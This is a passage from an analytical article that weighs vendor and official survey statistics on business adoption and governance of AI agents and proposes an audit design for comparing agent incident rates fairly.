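Small changes in a question's wording also alter how security staff appear to classify agents. Although 78% of security chiefs surveyed by Trellix counted agents as an insider risk, only 19% of organisations in DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* classed them as equivalent to human insiders. A security chief could accept the first description and reject the second, because an agent can be a risk inside the company without being much like an employee.

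Some vendor numbers deserve less weight than these. Gravitee announced that large firms in the United States and Britain run 3 million agents and that 47% of them are unmonitored or unsecured, and concluded that more than 1.5 million are ungoverned. But 47% of 3 million is 1.4 million, and the announcement does not explain how a survey of 750 executives produced the total. Exabeam's *AI Is Helping Security Teams* reports the views of 134 people who visited the security company's stand at a London conference. Because Exabeam sells tools for monitoring agents, these visitors are more likely than most people to be worried about monitoring them.

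### What official statistics can check

Estimates of adoption are much lower from national statistics offices, which don't sell agent software and survey businesses whether or not they have a particular interest in AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts AI use at 17% to 20% of American businesses from December 2025 to May 2026. The ONS reports that 35% of British businesses with at least ten employees use AI, up from about 12% in late 2023, and Eurostat reports that 20% of similar European businesses used it in 2025.

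The contrast is sharpest in early 2025, when Okta was asking 260 executives about agents. *AI Adoption Research*, commissioned by Britain's technology ministry (DSIT), surveyed 3,500 businesses by telephone between February and May that year. According to Technopolis, which helped carry out the research, only 16% used any AI technology, and agents were the least used type among those that did.

Okta's executives may have been right about their own companies despite the gap, because most businesses are small and a count of businesses gives small and large ones equal weight. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18% of American firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026, but those firms employed 32% of workers. It puts the rate at 50% to 60% among very large firms in information, professional services and finance.

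Adoption estimates also depend on the survey method. The Federal Reserve (2026) cites a review of 16 American surveys in which estimates of work-related AI adoption in mid-2024 ran from about 5% to 40%. The ONS explains that surveys of senior executives tend to give high figures because the question is whether a firm uses AI anywhere, while questions about particular workers or functions give lower ones. One executive survey cited by the ONS put adoption at 78% of American firms and 71% of British ones.

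Official statistics independently support two of the consultancies' claims, that AI use is growing and that large companies are ahead in adopting it. They also suggest that most use is still modest. Only 10% of the AI-using businesses in the ONS survey described their use as extensive, and 66% of American firms using AI relied on it solely to help people with tasks. An agent that issues refunds on its own would be unusual among these businesses.

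However, few of these statistics separate agents from other AI. The claim that 40% of large companies are scaling agents still depends on McKinsey, and the claims about missing strategies and frequent incidents come mainly from companies that sell remedies. Pan and colleagues provide independent evidence that the agents companies deployed in 2025 usually worked within tight limits, but their sample was small and consisted of willing participants.

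### Do companies that manage agents like staff get better results?

None of these surveys compares results between companies that manage agents like staff and companies that don't. Okta's survey comes closest to identifying the two groups. In 2026, 34% of the executives it surveyed said their organisation always treats agents, bots and automated systems with the same rigour as human workers. Okta infers that nearly two-thirds of organisations apply weaker controls to agents, but some of those organisations might set stricter limits on agents than on staff. Okta doesn't report whether the organisations in the 34% had fewer incidents than the rest.

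McKinsey found that organisations with clear ownership of responsible AI, particularly through specialist governance roles or audit and ethics teams, scored an average of 2.6 on its four-level maturity scale, compared with 1.8 for those with no clearly accountable function. Governance is one of the scale's five parts, so appointing an owner may raise the score without preventing errors such as incorrect refunds.

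Earlier, independent research by the ONS found that firms with stronger management practices were more likely to adopt AI and other advanced technologies. Those practices concern how companies manage people and operations, and a well-managed firm might choose to govern its agents as software. Wiles and colleagues did not measure whether agents perform better at companies that list them on their organisation charts.

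A simple survey of incidents could easily give a misleading comparison between companies, because those with good controls find a larger share of their agents' mistakes. Suppose one retailer keeps full audit trails and finds eight of the ten wrong refunds its agent makes in a month. Another keeps poor logs and finds only three of the 30 its agent makes. If both report the incidents they know about, the first retailer will appear to have the worse agent.

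An outside auditor could avoid this problem by checking the same number of randomly chosen refunds at each company. Researchers could then ask a group of companies to introduce separate agent identities and validation layers in a random order over a year, and compare the companies that had introduced them with those still waiting. They would need to record separately whether each company presents its agent as a colleague.
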